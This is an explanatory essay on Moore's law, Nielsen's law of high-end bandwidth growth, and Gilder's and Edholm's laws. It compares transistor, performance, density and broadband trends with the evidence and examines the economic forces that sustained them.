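The simplest substitute was to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores that each run at half speed can do the same total work as one at full speed, and they need less power because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, in a simple circuit of the 90-nanometre generation, a small increase in speed took about 60 times as much energy at a supply of 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

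Extra cores speed up a program only if enough of its work can run in parallel. If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Before 2005, old software sped up whenever its owner bought a new computer, but afterwards programmers often had to rewrite it to make it faster.

Specialised hardware can gain more, because a circuit built for one task wastes less energy on fetching and decoding instructions. NVIDIA's Rubin has 62% more transistors than its previous design, Blackwell, and most of the added transistors went to the work that AI companies pay for. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast at training AI models with four-bit numbers. But its speed on general calculations with the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations use fell from 40 to 33 trillion a second, according to NVIDIA, which is slightly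 below Hopper's 34.

An AI chip can improve faster than Moore's law on AI workloads without getting any faster at the high-precision arithmetic physicists use. Some of the AI gain comes from using fewer bits per number, which has a limit. Going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

Stacking adds transistors without adding area. It already works very well for storage, and in 2022 Micron sold a flash memory package with 16 dies, each with 232 layers of cells, for a total of 5.3 trillion transistors. Processors are harder to stack because they produce far more heat, and stacking loses the cooling advantage of flat chips that Moore counted on in 1965. Researchers are still trying to stack them. *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) describes a University of Illinois method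 that places thin silicon membranes on a wafer. In June 2026, IBM showed a prototype whose stacked design doubles transistor density.

Packaging several dies together also lets manufacturers mix processes. AMD's server processors of November 2026 make the computing dies on TSMC's 2-nanometre process and the die for external connections on an older 6-nanometre one. (TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for both AMD and NVIDIA.)

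### Four trends with one name

People use "Moore's law" for trends in the number of transistors on a chip, their density, their cost and the speed of the computer. For about 30 years these all improved together, so it made little difference which one people meant. The trends then slowed at different times.

| Trend | When it slowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of one core | about 2003–2005 | Growth fell from 52% a year to 23%, and later to under 4% |
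| Cost per transistor | about 2012, disputed | Google's figures show no fall after the 28-nanometre generation |
| Density | mid-2010s | Intel's 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late |
| Component count | 2020s by the die, not clearly by the package | Hopper to Rubin |

The performance figures come from the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, who tracked the best scores on standard tests. Performance doubled every 20 months before 2003, then took more than three years to double, and by the late 2010s took about 20 years. Moore's law failed first, and badly, for buyers who thought of it as a promise of faster computers.

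The evidence on cost is weaker because manufacturers keep their costs secret. Milind Shah of Google told a chip conference in December 2023 that the cost of a transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation. Intel had claimed in 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling on schedule. Both may be right, because Google pays a price that includes the manufacturer's profit, while Intel was describing its production costs. The rising cost of factories and research affects both the price and the production cost.

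Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, conceded in 2015 that the interval between generations of denser chips was closer to two and a half years than two. The next generation, at 10 nanometres, was due in 2016 but did not reach the market in volume until 2019.

The component count held up longest, probably because it is the easiest of the four measures to increase by spending more. A company that cannot shrink its transistors fast enough can still make a larger die, or put two dies in a package, and charge more. This makes the count a poor early warning of a slowdown. In 2005 it showed nothing unusual, even though single-core speed was already falling behind.

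### Predictions of the end

Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law for almost as long as it has had a name. For example, many expected optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns, to become useless by the mid-1980s because the lines would be too fine for light to draw. Some firms developed expensive alternatives, and Dennard and colleagues planned to print their small transistors with electron beams.

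The physics behind the worry was sound. The narrowest line in a dense pattern that a lens can print in one exposure is about

0.25 × wavelength / aperture

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Engineers attacked every term. They replaced mercury lamps with lasers of shorter wavelength, down to 193 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.93 that gives lines of 52 nanometres. Filling the gap between lens and wafer with water raised the aperture to 1.35 and brought the limit down to 36. Printing a layer in several exposures got around the limit altogether, at a price. From about 2019 manufacturers also used extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for which an aperture of 0.33 gives about 10.

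Other predictions fared differently:

| Year | Prediction | Reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Intel engineers: the standard gate insulator will reach its limit | Electrons tunnel through very thin layers | Intel changed the material in 2007 |
| 2001 | Pat Gelsinger of Intel: on current trends, chips will soon run as hot as a nuclear reactor | Power per unit area was rising exponentially | Designers stopped raising clock speeds |
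| 2013 | Robert Colwell of the US defence research agency DARPA: the law could end as early as 2020 | New generations would stop paying for themselves | TSMC began 3-nanometre production in 2022 and 2-nanometre in 2025 |
| 2016 | The industry's own roadmap: transistors will stop shrinking after 2021 | Stacking would be a better investment | Density kept rising, but slowly |

In 1998, Thompson, Packan and Bohr warned in *MOS Scaling* that gate insulators made of silicon dioxide were becoming so thin, a few atoms across, that electrons would pass straight through them. They called for a material that has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer, and Intel adopted one based on hafnium. In a passage quoted on the chip company Rambus's blog, Bohr later wrote that Dennard's rules were no longer enough but that "ours is a very inventive industry". His examples included metal gates, silicon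 stretched so that charge moves through it faster, and transistors with a gate on several sides.

That optimism was justified for the gate insulator but not for the supply voltage. Both problems were forms of leakage that specialists had foreseen, and they appeared at about the same time. In guidelines published in 1995, Dennard and two co-authors expected both to stay manageable until 2004, which was almost exactly right. Engineers could replace the insulator material, but the limit on supply voltage came from temperature, which they could not practically change. Gates on several sides bring S closer to its floor of 60 millivolts but not below it.

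Predictions of an end to scaling have therefore been most accurate when they relied on a quantity with no substitute. Most of the failed predictions assumed that the current technique was the only one. Even the successful predictions covered only speed and power, not the component count.

### Dead, slowing or on schedule

In September 2022 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead. Within days Gelsinger, by then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". They were mostly talking about different trends. Huang, who was defending the price of new graphics cards, meant that customers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money. Gelsinger, who wanted customers for Intel's factories, meant the number of transistors in a package, which he expected to reach a trillion by 2030. To reach a trillion by then, the transistor count of Rubin's processor dies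 would need to double about 1.6 times in four years, or once every two and a half years.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of the processors in Wikipedia's list, finds a doubling every 2.12 years since 1970. When the list is split at the median year, the doubling time is 2.08 years in the earlier half and 2.44 in the later half. The difference is not statistically significant, and its headline conclusion is that the law still holds. That conclusion is too strong, because the test had little power to detect a slowdown. The later half of the list mixes very different kinds of processor, and its trend line explains only 35% of the variation, compared with 88% in the earlier half. The estimated slowdown is also not small, since it would reduce growth over ten years from 28-fold to 17-fold.

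Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, reached the opposite conclusion using a new processor database that he and colleagues at MIT compiled. He compared the average transistor count of each year's conventional processors from 1975 to 2025 with the path Moore's law predicts, and wrote that the law is "definitely slowing". His average reflects the typical processor and leaves out AI chips like Rubin, so its growth can slow while the largest products stay on trend. Koomey's conclusion is the better supported of the two for the law as most people understand it.

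A long-run average can hide a slowdown. If a count doubled every two years for 40 years and then every three years for 15, its average doubling time over the whole period would be 2.2 years, and it would look as if the law still held.

Chipmakers' plans imply slow growth in density. In April 2025 TSMC announced that its A14 process, due in 2028, would fit at least 20% more logic into the same area than its 2-nanometre process of 2025. If 20% in three years became the norm, density would take about 11 years to double. Roadmaps still extend to 2038. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the Belgian research centre imec expects to stack the two types of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other from the 0.7-nanometre generation. These generation names no longer measure any part of the transistor. Atoms in a silicon crystal are about 0.24 nanometres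 apart, so a 0.3-nanometre transistor would be barely one atom wide. Imec now describes progress by the size of a standard circuit cell, which changes the meaning of Moore's law again.

Absolute physical limits have had little to do with the slowdown so far. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises an MIT Technology Review article that puts current computing speed about 35 orders of magnitude below the limits set by quantum mechanics and information theory. The article also reports that other exponential trends have weakened. Computation per unit of energy has begun to improve more slowly, the density of magnetic storage is barely increasing, and the capacity of optical fibre is levelling off. A forecaster who relied on the distance to the ultimate limits would not have expected these slowdowns.

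## What Nielsen's law claimed and how well it held

On April 5, 1998, Nielsen wrote on his website that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. The speed of his own connections grew at close to that rate for years afterwards, and the fastest home services on sale have kept up with it. The average household's speed has grown more slowly, and its data use has grown more slowly still.

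### The claim of 1998

Nielsen's high-end user is someone who will pay extra but wants well-tested equipment from an ordinary shop, which excludes the few enthusiasts with faster, more exotic connections. In 1998 such a person might have had an ISDN line, a digital telephone line that carried about 128,000 bits per second. Most people had much slower connections. Nielsen advised designers to make their pages work well over a modem of 28,800 bits per second, according to a summary on Usable Web, a directory of articles on web design.

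Just as Moore took his first data from his own company, Nielsen took his from his own connections, starting with a 300-bit-per-second modem in 1984. By 1998 he had measured growth in speed of 53% a year, which he rounded to 50%, CircleID reports. One person's connections are weak evidence for a law, because each jump depends on when he chose to upgrade and what his local company offered. But they record what a paying customer had at home, which many more ambitious forecasts of the time ignored.

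He expected average speeds to grow more slowly than high-end speeds, and gave three reasons:

- Telecoms companies are cautious. They have to dig up streets and put equipment into hundreds of thousands of local exchanges, which costs billions of dollars and takes years.
- Customers are reluctant to pay. A computer that is twice as fast runs software twice as fast, but a modem that is twice as fast does not load pages twice as fast, because the rest of the network and the website's own computers also cause delays.
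- The user base keeps broadening. Newcomers tend to buy cheap, slow connections, which pulls the average down.

The last effect can hide progress completely. Suppose ten users with a speed of 100 all upgrade to 150, and ten newcomers join at 30. The average falls from 100 to 90, even though every existing user's speed has risen by 50%. Nielsen (1998) had reported a similar effect in software two weeks earlier, in *The Increasing Conservatism of Web Users*. The share of people who switched to a new version of the Netscape browser each week had dropped from 2% to 1%, partly because the web's audience had spread beyond enthusiasts.

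Nielsen used the law to estimate how long designers would have to keep pages small. At 28,800 bits per second, a page of 36,000 bytes takes ten seconds to download. He expected slow downloads to dominate web design until about 2003. By then, high-end users would have the speed of a T-1 line, a business connection of about 1.5 million bits per second (Mbps), and pages would load in under a second. He expected everyone else to reach that speed two or three years later.

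This forecast was roughly right. Horrigan (2005), of the Pew Internet Project, found that 35% of Americans with internet access at home had a high-speed connection in November 2003, and 53% in May 2005. Many of those lines were slower than a T-1, so the figures support Nielsen's timing better than the speeds he predicted.

Nielsen's second forecast, that bandwidth would remain the "gating factor" in how good the internet felt to use, did worse. He based it on a comparison between his 50% a year and the 18-month version of Moore's law, which he put at 60% a year. Moore's actual two-year doubling is only 41% a year, which is slower than Nielsen's rate for bandwidth. Single-core processor speed also fell behind, since its growth slowed sharply at about the time Nielsen expected web pages to become fast. *Does More Bandwidth Really Not Matter (Much)?* (2025) examined 45 websites under conditions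 from four mobile networks in 57 US cities and found that bandwidth was the main limit for 18% of the sites. The paper presents even this share as a challenge to the accepted view that extra bandwidth hardly matters any more.

### How the starting point changes the result

By 2008 Nielsen had a 16 Mbps cable connection, 122 times as fast as the ISDN line he had installed in 1996. His connection speed had grown by 49% a year, almost exactly as he had forecast. It reached 31 Mbps in 2010 and 58 Mbps in 2013. The table compares these speeds with two projections of 50% annual growth, one starting from the 1984 modem and the other from the ISDN line.

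| Year | Nielsen's connection | 50% a year from 1984 | 50% a year from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 128 kbps | 39 kbps | 128 kbps |
| 2008 | 16 Mbps | 5 Mbps | 17 Mbps |
| 2010 | 31 Mbps | 11 Mbps | 37 Mbps |
| 2013 | 58 Mbps | 38 Mbps | 126 Mbps |
| 2026 | | 7.5 Gbps | 24.5 Gbps |
| 2030 | | 38 Gbps | 124 Gbps |

(A kbps is a thousand bits per second and a Gbps is a billion.)

Nielsen's 2013 connection was 50% faster than the law predicts from his 1984 speed, but less than half as fast as it predicts from his 1996 speed. His speed grew by 52% a year from 1984 to 2013, but by 43% a year from 1996 to 2013. Both rates are close enough to the law's 50% to look like a success, but they lead to quite different forecasts. Extended from 58 Mbps in 2013, the higher rate gives about 13.6 Gbps in 2026 and the lower gives about 6.2 Gbps.

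The two projections in the table grow at the same rate, so they never meet. In 1996 the ISDN line was 3.3 times as fast as the projection from 1984, and the projections differ by that ratio in every later year. Their dates for any given speed are therefore about three years apart, which is tolerable for a company planning its network but poor for anyone who needs the speed in a particular year.

The modem of 1984 may also not have been high-end. The IEEE Spectrum article on Edholm's law puts home access in 1980 at 1,200 bits per second. If Nielsen had started from that speed in 1984, he would have found growth of 45% a year to 2013, and the law would imply 30 Gbps for 2026.

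The calculated growth rate depends on the dates used as well as the speeds. Nielsen got his ISDN line in 1996 and still had it in 1998. Growth from the modem to that line was 66% a year if the line is dated to 1996, and 54% if it is dated to 1998, which is close to the 53% he reported. Growth from the ISDN line to the 2008 cable connection was 49% a year counted from 1996 and 62% counted from 1998. CircleID mistakenly gives the 49% as the rate for the ten years after 1998. Nielsen may well have fitted his first rate to several connections, so there is no need to suspect him of picking dates, but a different and equally reasonable choice would have made the law look much less steady.

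Nielsen's last data points show a slowdown, with his connection speed growing by 29% a year from 2008 to 2013 and by 23% a year from 2010 to 2013. He noticed that the 2013 upgrade was a bit below the trend and hoped for better next time. Five years of one customer's upgrades can't establish that the trend had changed, but they do show how easy it is to miss such a change on a long logarithmic chart.

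Nielsen updated his article again in 2019, and CircleID judged that the law had held steady for 36 years. The Fiber Broadband Association's *netElastic vBNG Helps Fiber Broadband Providers Achieve Terabit Speeds* (2023) calls the fit between 1983 and 2023 remarkably close. This article promotes network software to companies that might worry about running out of capacity, so it is weak evidence on its own.

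### The fastest services on sale

The speeds that internet providers offer are a check on the law that doesn't depend on Nielsen's own home connection. In 2022, Google Fiber was about to charge $125 a month for 5 Gbps and $150 for 8 Gbps, and was testing 20 Gbps, according to the telecommunications blog IP Carrier (2022). The cable company Comcast launched a 10 Gbps home service at around the same time, according to a list of industry news from IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society.

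The law implies a speed of 2.2 Gbps in 2023 when projected from 1984 and 7.3 Gbps when projected from 1996, so a 10 Gbps service was faster than both. In 2026 the same service would still exceed the projection from 1984, 7.5 Gbps, but would be less than half the projection from 1996. An 8 Gbps plan at $150 a month fits Nielsen's definition fairly well because it is a premium product that needs no special expertise, but it is sold only where a company has laid fibre, and Nielsen's high-end user could in principle live anywhere.

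The fastest services on sale had exceeded the law's predictions before. Next TV's *Chart of the Week* describes a graph by the equipment maker Arris that compared 25 years of top speeds with Nielsen's law and reached 73 Gbps in 2030. A line rising 50% a year to that point would pass 300 Mbps in 2016, but Verizon and Comcast announced 300 Mbps services in 2012. This agrees with Knittle's estimate that the top speeds on sale had grown by closer to 60% a year than 50%.

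Top offers move in large steps, however, which makes them unreliable starting points for forecasts. Google Fiber's fastest plan stayed at 1 Gbps for most of the 2010s, doubled in 2020 and then quadrupled within about three years. A forecaster who applied Nielsen's 50% to Google's first gigabit service would have expected more than 50 Gbps by 2022. Forecasts for 2030 differ for the same reason, even though they all assume growth of about 50% a year. Arris's line gives 73 Gbps, IP Carrier expects 85 to 100 Gbps, and extrapolating from Nielsen's own connections gives anywhere from 38 to 124 Gbps.

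### Speed offered, speed bought and data used

Broadband growth can be measured by the speed offered (the fastest plan on sale), the speed bought (the plans households subscribe to), or the data used each month. Writers on broadband often treat growth in any of these as support for Nielsen's law, which is about a particular kind of buyer.

IP Carrier's *Gigabit Services are Right on Schedule* (2022), for example, takes figures from the measurement firm OpenVault as a sign that the law continues to operate. OpenVault found that more than half of US home accounts had plans of 200 to 400 Mbps, when about half had been on 100 to 200 Mbps little more than a year earlier. But these are ordinary accounts, while the law describes high-end users, and a doubling in little more than a year is too fast for 50% annual growth. Plans can also get faster without any decision by the customer, as Nielsen's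 own did in 2013, when his line went to 58 Mbps without even a new modem.

According to the same figures, more than 15% of US accounts were on gigabit plans in 2022. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, reports that about 3% of households had connections of 1 Gbps or more in 2019 and 33% did in 2023. Either the share roughly doubled in a year or the two counts differ in method. In both counts, once fast connections were on sale, they spread much faster than speeds grew.

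Average speeds have risen more slowly than the law's 50% a year. IP Carrier's *In U.S., Internet Access Speed Doubles or Triples Every 5 Years* (2016) cites estimates, including some from the US communications regulator, that the average rose by 300% between 2011 and 2016. That is a quadrupling, or 32% a year, though the headline suggests that the blog may have meant a tripling, or 25% a year. The post also states that high-end speeds double every year and so rise tenfold in five years, but doubling every year would give a 32-fold rise, and a tenfold rise in five years is 58% a year.

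Nielsen had sound reasons to expect the mass of users to trail the high end, but the gap grew larger than the two or three years he predicted. By March 2026 the median US home connection tested on the website Speedtest downloaded at about 310 Mbps. Assuming 50% growth a year, that is eight years behind the trend line from 1984 and eleven years behind the one from 1996. The true lag is probably shorter, because a speed test often measures a household's weak wi-fi rather than the connection it pays for. But even a median of 1 Gbps would be five years behind the 1984 trend line.

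The FTTH Council Europe, which promotes fibre connections to homes, tested whether broadband speeds had followed Nielsen's law and whether demand had risen with them. Advanced Television's *Broadband improvements show 'Neilsen's Law'* reports that speeds rose by more than 50% a year, while data use in high-end homes rose by 20%. If both rates lasted for ten years, speed would grow 58-fold and use only sixfold, so the average line would be idle for far more of the day. The finding is more credible because it is awkward for a group that wants more fibre.

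American data use has grown more slowly still. POTs and PANs' *Broadband Usage 3Q 2024*, a blog post on OpenVault's figures, puts the rise in average monthly use at roughly 53% over four years, or 11% a year. OpenVault counts a household as a power user if it uses more than a terabyte (a trillion bytes) in a month. A 300 Mbps line running continuously could carry about 97 terabytes in that time, so a household can qualify while using about 1% of its line's capacity. People buy faster connections to shorten their waits, and total use is a poor measure of how much they value that.

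Capacity between countries has also grown at less than half of Nielsen's rate. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) gives the research firm TeleGeography's latest figures. (A Tbps is a trillion bits per second.) Capacity grew by 23% in the year to mid-2026, the same as its average annual rate over four years, and traffic grew by 24% a year. The four-year average for capacity was 24% in *Total International Bandwidth Now Sits at 1,835 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2025) and 28% in *Total International Internet Bandwidth Now Stands at 1,217 Tbps* (TeleGeography, 2023), so growth slowed after the pandemic and then levelled out.

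International capacity is a poor stand-in for home speeds. It can overstate their growth because it rises when more people come online, even if nobody's connection improves. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, found in *Unrelenting global consumption of Internet data continues to drive demand* (2022) that use of international bandwidth had grown by 33% a year over five years, but by only 22% a year per user. International capacity can also understate growth in home speeds, because large content companies run private networks and keep copies of popular videos near their viewers, and this traffic never appears on the public international links. Brodsky reports that the private networks are growing faster than the public ones.

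| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest US plans on sale, to 2016 | about 60% | 1.5 years | 110-fold |
| Nielsen's connections, 1984–2013 | 52% | 1.7 years | 66-fold |
| Nielsen's connections, 1996–2013 | 43% | 1.9 years | 36-fold |
| Average US speed, 2011–2016 | about 32% | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| International capacity, 2022–2026 | 23% | 3.3 years | 8-fold |
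| Data used in high-end European homes | 20% | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
| Data used by the average US customer, 2020–2024 | 11% | 6.5 years | 3-fold |

The rows of this table cover different periods, so part of the spread may come from a general slowdown. Even so, any row could be described as "the growth of bandwidth", and using the wrong one could put a ten-year projection off by a factor of nearly 40.

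### Gilder's law and Edholm's law

A year before Nielsen, the technology writer George Gilder made a far bolder forecast in *Fiber Keeps Its Promise* (1997). He wrote that the total bandwidth of communications systems would triple every year for the next 25 years. *The Twenty Laws of the Telecosm* (2001), taken from his book *Telecosm*, raised the rate to a doubling of communications power every six months, or fourfold growth a year.

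Gilder had good technical reasons for optimism. Fibre networks used to convert light into electrical signals and back whenever a signal needed strengthening, and the electronics limited each fibre to about 2.5 Gbps. A new amplifier, a short stretch of glass treated with erbium, could strengthen the light directly. It worked on many wavelengths at once, so engineers could send a separate stream of data on each one through the same fibre. In 1996 three laboratories each sent a terabit per second down a single fibre. The telephone company MCI was raising the capacity of its main lines from 45 Mbps to 40 Gbps, almost 900-fold, in about three years.

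Nielsen knew of such results. He mentioned that Bell Labs had sent a terabit per second down one fibre, but added that this would not bring huge increases to ordinary users any time soon. He and Gilder disagreed because Gilder looked at what a fibre could carry, while Nielsen looked at the speed people got at home, which also depended on companies paying to lay cables and customers paying for the service.

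Platformonomics' *The Gilder Fallacy* (2005) makes this criticism directly. It grants that fibre was improving faster than computer chips in the laboratory, but points out that customers did not see matching improvements in price or speed. It blames telephone companies' pricing, local taxes and the cost of running the last stretch of line to each home. Only a company that built its own network could improve at the laboratory's rate. The blog also quotes the computer scientist Jim Gray, who found that telecoms prices had fallen much more slowly over 40 years than those of any other information technology.

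Gilder put the average traffic on all the world's networks at roughly one terabit per second (Tbps) in 1996. At his rate of tripling every year, it would have reached about 850 billion Tbps in 2021. TeleGeography's total for that year was less than 1,000 Tbps. That total covers only internet links between countries, and Gilder was writing about capacity of every kind, but differences in definition don't explain a factor of about a billion.

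Better evidence was available at the time. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that internet traffic was growing by about 100% a year, less than people often claimed. Gilder nevertheless wrote in 2000 that "fears of a bandwidth glut are groundless", shortly before the fibre investment boom ended in a glut.

Edholm's law instead compares three kinds of connection. Phil Edholm, the chief technology officer of the equipment maker Nortel, noticed that their speeds rise along roughly parallel lines on a logarithmic scale, so each slower kind reaches a given speed some years after the next faster one. In about 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum, the speeds were roughly 100 kbps for mobile networks, 1 to 2 Mbps for connections such as wi-fi that people can carry from place to place but not use on the move, and 100 Mbps for fixed office networks.

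The claim that home speeds double about every 18 months, which IP Carrier calls Edholm's law, was a remark by Hossein Eslambolchi of AT&T, reported in the same magazine article as Edholm's law. Edholm's own idea is about the lag between technologies, and is useful even without a view on the growth rate. However, the growth lines for the three kinds of network were not very parallel. In the five years before the article, office networks had become ten times faster, mobile networks 10 to 20 times, and the middle group at least 18 times. If the lines were extended, mobile and wi-fi speeds would converge around 2030.

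### Whether households will want more

Edholm thought people might eventually need no more speed, since the human eye can take in only so much. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, suggested a much lower limit in 1995, when he wrote that it was hard to find a use for more than 6 Mbps per person (quoted in Elon University's database of predictions).

Negroponte was not far wrong about how much speed people use, even though companies now sell 10 Gbps connections. A second IEEE Spectrum article, on mobile networks, gives 15 Mbps as the rate Netflix needs for high-end 4K video. That is two and a half times his limit, while the speed of a good home connection rose many thousandfold. Four people could each watch a separate 4K film on 60 Mbps. The article adds that upgrading from a few hundred Mbps to 1 Gbps makes little or no noticeable difference to most people, and compares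 very fast connections with supersonic air travel, which worked but never found a mass market.

A forecaster of bandwidth demand quoted by Telecompetitor also doubted that the growth would last. He accepted that Nielsen's law had correctly predicted the speed of the fastest cable service on sale since 1983, but wrote that the conventional wisdom of endless 50% growth "appears to be wrong". IP Carrier's *How Cloonan's Curve Suggests Cable Operators Can Extend the Life of HFC* (2021) suggests that headline internet speeds could lose their appeal, just as buyers paid less attention to processor clock speeds once those stopped rising.

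The usual reply is that new uses have always appeared. Next TV recalls that people once thought a 1 Mbps cable modem was more than anyone would ever need. Doug Dawson, the consultant who wrote CircleID's article, saw schools outgrow seemingly oversized gigabit connections within a decade, and networks fill up in half the time engineers had planned for. But a school's needs can grow simply because more of its hundreds of pupils go online at once, and a household can't add users in the same way.

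The slow growth in data use favours the sceptics for now. Top speeds could keep rising anyway, because companies can go on advertising faster plans as long as they are cheap to provide, whether or not customers use the full speed. Nielsen's law could then continue to describe the plans on sale, even if it had little connection with what people do online.

AI is the most likely new use, but it has added little traffic so far. Network operators told TeleGeography that AI had not caused a surge in public internet traffic. Brodsky also cites a March 2026 study by the company AppLogic, in which AI traffic on fixed networks grew by 90% in 2025 but remained negligible compared with video and social media. If AI made up 1% of traffic and kept growing at 90% a year while everything else grew at 20%, it would take ten years to match all other traffic.

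## Economic pressure behind chips and networks

A technology trend lasts only as long as someone pays for the next step. Chipmakers could usually pay for a new generation of chips with sales of the last one, and a company that fell a generation behind lost its customers. Network companies, however, had to spend most of the money before they had any customers. In the late 1990s they spent far too much, largely because they believed a false figure for how fast internet traffic was growing.

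### How cheap chips paid for cheaper ones

When components get cheaper, people find uses for them that used to cost too much. The extra sales pay for research and new factories, which make components cheaper again. But if the price of a component halves in two years, customers must buy at least twice as many, or the industry's revenue falls and it has less to spend on further research and factories.

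Hard disks show how strongly demand can respond to falling prices. According to industry figures in Odlyzko's *Implications for the Long Distance Network*, the average price of a gigabyte of disk storage fell from about $283 in 1995 to $20 in 1999. Customers bought 19 times as much storage, so the makers' revenue rose by 35%. If they had bought only ten times as much, revenue would have fallen by 30%.

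Companies also spent more each year on computing as a whole, even as it rapidly got cheaper. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) put the price of processing power at $230 per million instructions per second in 1991 and $3.42 in 1997, a 67-fold fall. Yet information technology's share of the US economy grew from 6.1% in 1990 to an estimated 8.2% in 1998. Part of the increased spending went to chipmakers.

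### The contest over memory chips

The loop gave chipmakers the money for the next generation, and competition kept them from delaying it. The clearest case is dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer. DRAM chips from different companies are interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. The cost of making a chip also falls quickly as output grows, so the first company to sell a new generation can raise its output and cut its price while its rivals are still setting up. If the price falls by 30% a year, a company that arrives two years late sells its first chips for about half of what the leader got for its first, and they cost more to make than the leader's current chips.

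In the mid-1970s American companies dominated this market, and Japanese companies were several years behind. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government brought five of them (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi) into joint research on manufacturing. The government contributed about $250 million, or 40% of the cost.

The 64-kilobit chip was the decisive generation. Most American companies tried to get ahead by using new techniques that would also serve the following generation, and almost all ran into unexpected problems. The Japanese companies instead enlarged and improved their existing 16-kilobit designs, and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world DRAM market, and in 1985 Intel, Moore's company, stopped making DRAM.

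The American companies lost because they were too ambitious. Companies that moved much faster or slower than the usual pace lost out to competitors, which may help explain why the trend was steady as well as fast.

Having rivals in two countries also made a general delay less likely. Before Japanese companies entered the market, a mistake shared by most American companies would have postponed the new chip. If each country's industry had a one in three chance of a long delay, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of both being late would be one in nine. This is one episode, however, and it was shaped by government money as well as competition.

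### Did the forecast make itself true?

Many writers call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) argued that the law influenced progress because people in the industry used it to decide what to develop and where to invest. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double their component counts in two years will spend whatever it takes to keep up, and its rivals will do the same. Moore eventually took a similar view, saying that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

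A shared expectation was useful because no company could produce a new generation of chips alone. Each generation needed finer lenses, new light-sensitive chemicals, better etching machines and more precise inspection tools, which came from different suppliers and had to be ready at about the same time. A supplier that was ready two years early earned nothing until the others caught up, and one that was late delayed everyone else. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* adds that chipmakers such as Intel did little long-range research of their own and left it to suppliers, universities and governments. These groups could not see one another's plans, so they needed a common target.

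From the early 1990s, the US chip industry wrote its Moore's law target into a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. For each coming generation of chips, the roadmap listed a year and the line widths, materials and equipment chipmakers would need by then. It marked in red the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet. A lens maker or a university laboratory could look up which problems were still open and how many years remained to solve them. The historian David Brock, cited in IEEE Spectrum, compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, something the industry's leading institutions agreed to keep in force.

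Others give most of the credit to the physics of shrinking components. IEEE Spectrum cites Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, who thinks the trend is inherent in the materials and that people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. Each generation fitted about twice as many components into the same area, and until the mid-2000s the smaller ones were also faster. Those gains gave companies a reason to shrink components with or without Moore's law, but they don't explain why the industry did it every two or three years instead of every five.

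To tell coordination from mere description, one can look for cases where the expectation and the engineering pulled apart. Four are informative.

- **Before the law was famous.** Component counts doubled almost every year from 1959 to 1975, when hardly anyone treated the trend as a target. Moore himself did not think that anybody planned a business around his 1975 forecast. The early trend therefore needed no prophecy.
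- **Hard disks.** The storage capacity that disk makers shipped roughly doubled every year from 1995 to 1999, with annual growth between 93% and 127%, although their trend had no law of comparable fame. Steady exponential growth can evidently happen without one.
- **Generations that came early.** The 1994 roadmap scheduled the 180-nanometre generation for 2001, but chipmakers reached it in 1999 and the authors had to bring the date forward. Companies treated the date as the slowest pace they could risk, and raced each other to beat it.
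- **Clock speeds.** The 2001 roadmap expected processors to run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. Desktop processors were still below 4 gigahertz that year. The same companies had used the same planning process for density, where they came much closer to their targets.

The last case is the strongest evidence against the idea that belief set the pace, because heat limited progress even though expectation and competition were both present. MacKenzie allowed for this, writing that expectations can fail when the physical and social world resists them.

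Coordination probably kept suppliers on the same schedule and made each generation less likely to be late, especially from the 1990s. There is little evidence that it raised the long-run rate of progress, and such evidence would be hard to find because nobody can observe the same industry without a roadmap. Wright's law, the rule that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, offers another explanation that doesn't require a shared belief.

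### The rising price of a steady pace

A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows how fast a technology improved but not how much the improvement cost. For chips, that cost rose for decades.

Under Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. A new factory cost about $14 million in 1966 and about $1.5 billion in the mid-1990s, not far below the $2 billion or so the rule implies. TSMC said in 2017 that its factory for 3-nanometre chips would cost more than $20 billion, and production there began in 2022.

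That is about 1,400 times the price in 1966, before allowing for inflation and for the much larger output of the newer factory. But it is far less than the roughly $230 billion that Rock's law predicts from fourteen doublings between 1966 and 2022. The actual doubling time was a little over five years, so people who extrapolated the cost trend to show that Moore's law must soon become unaffordable overestimated how fast costs would rise.

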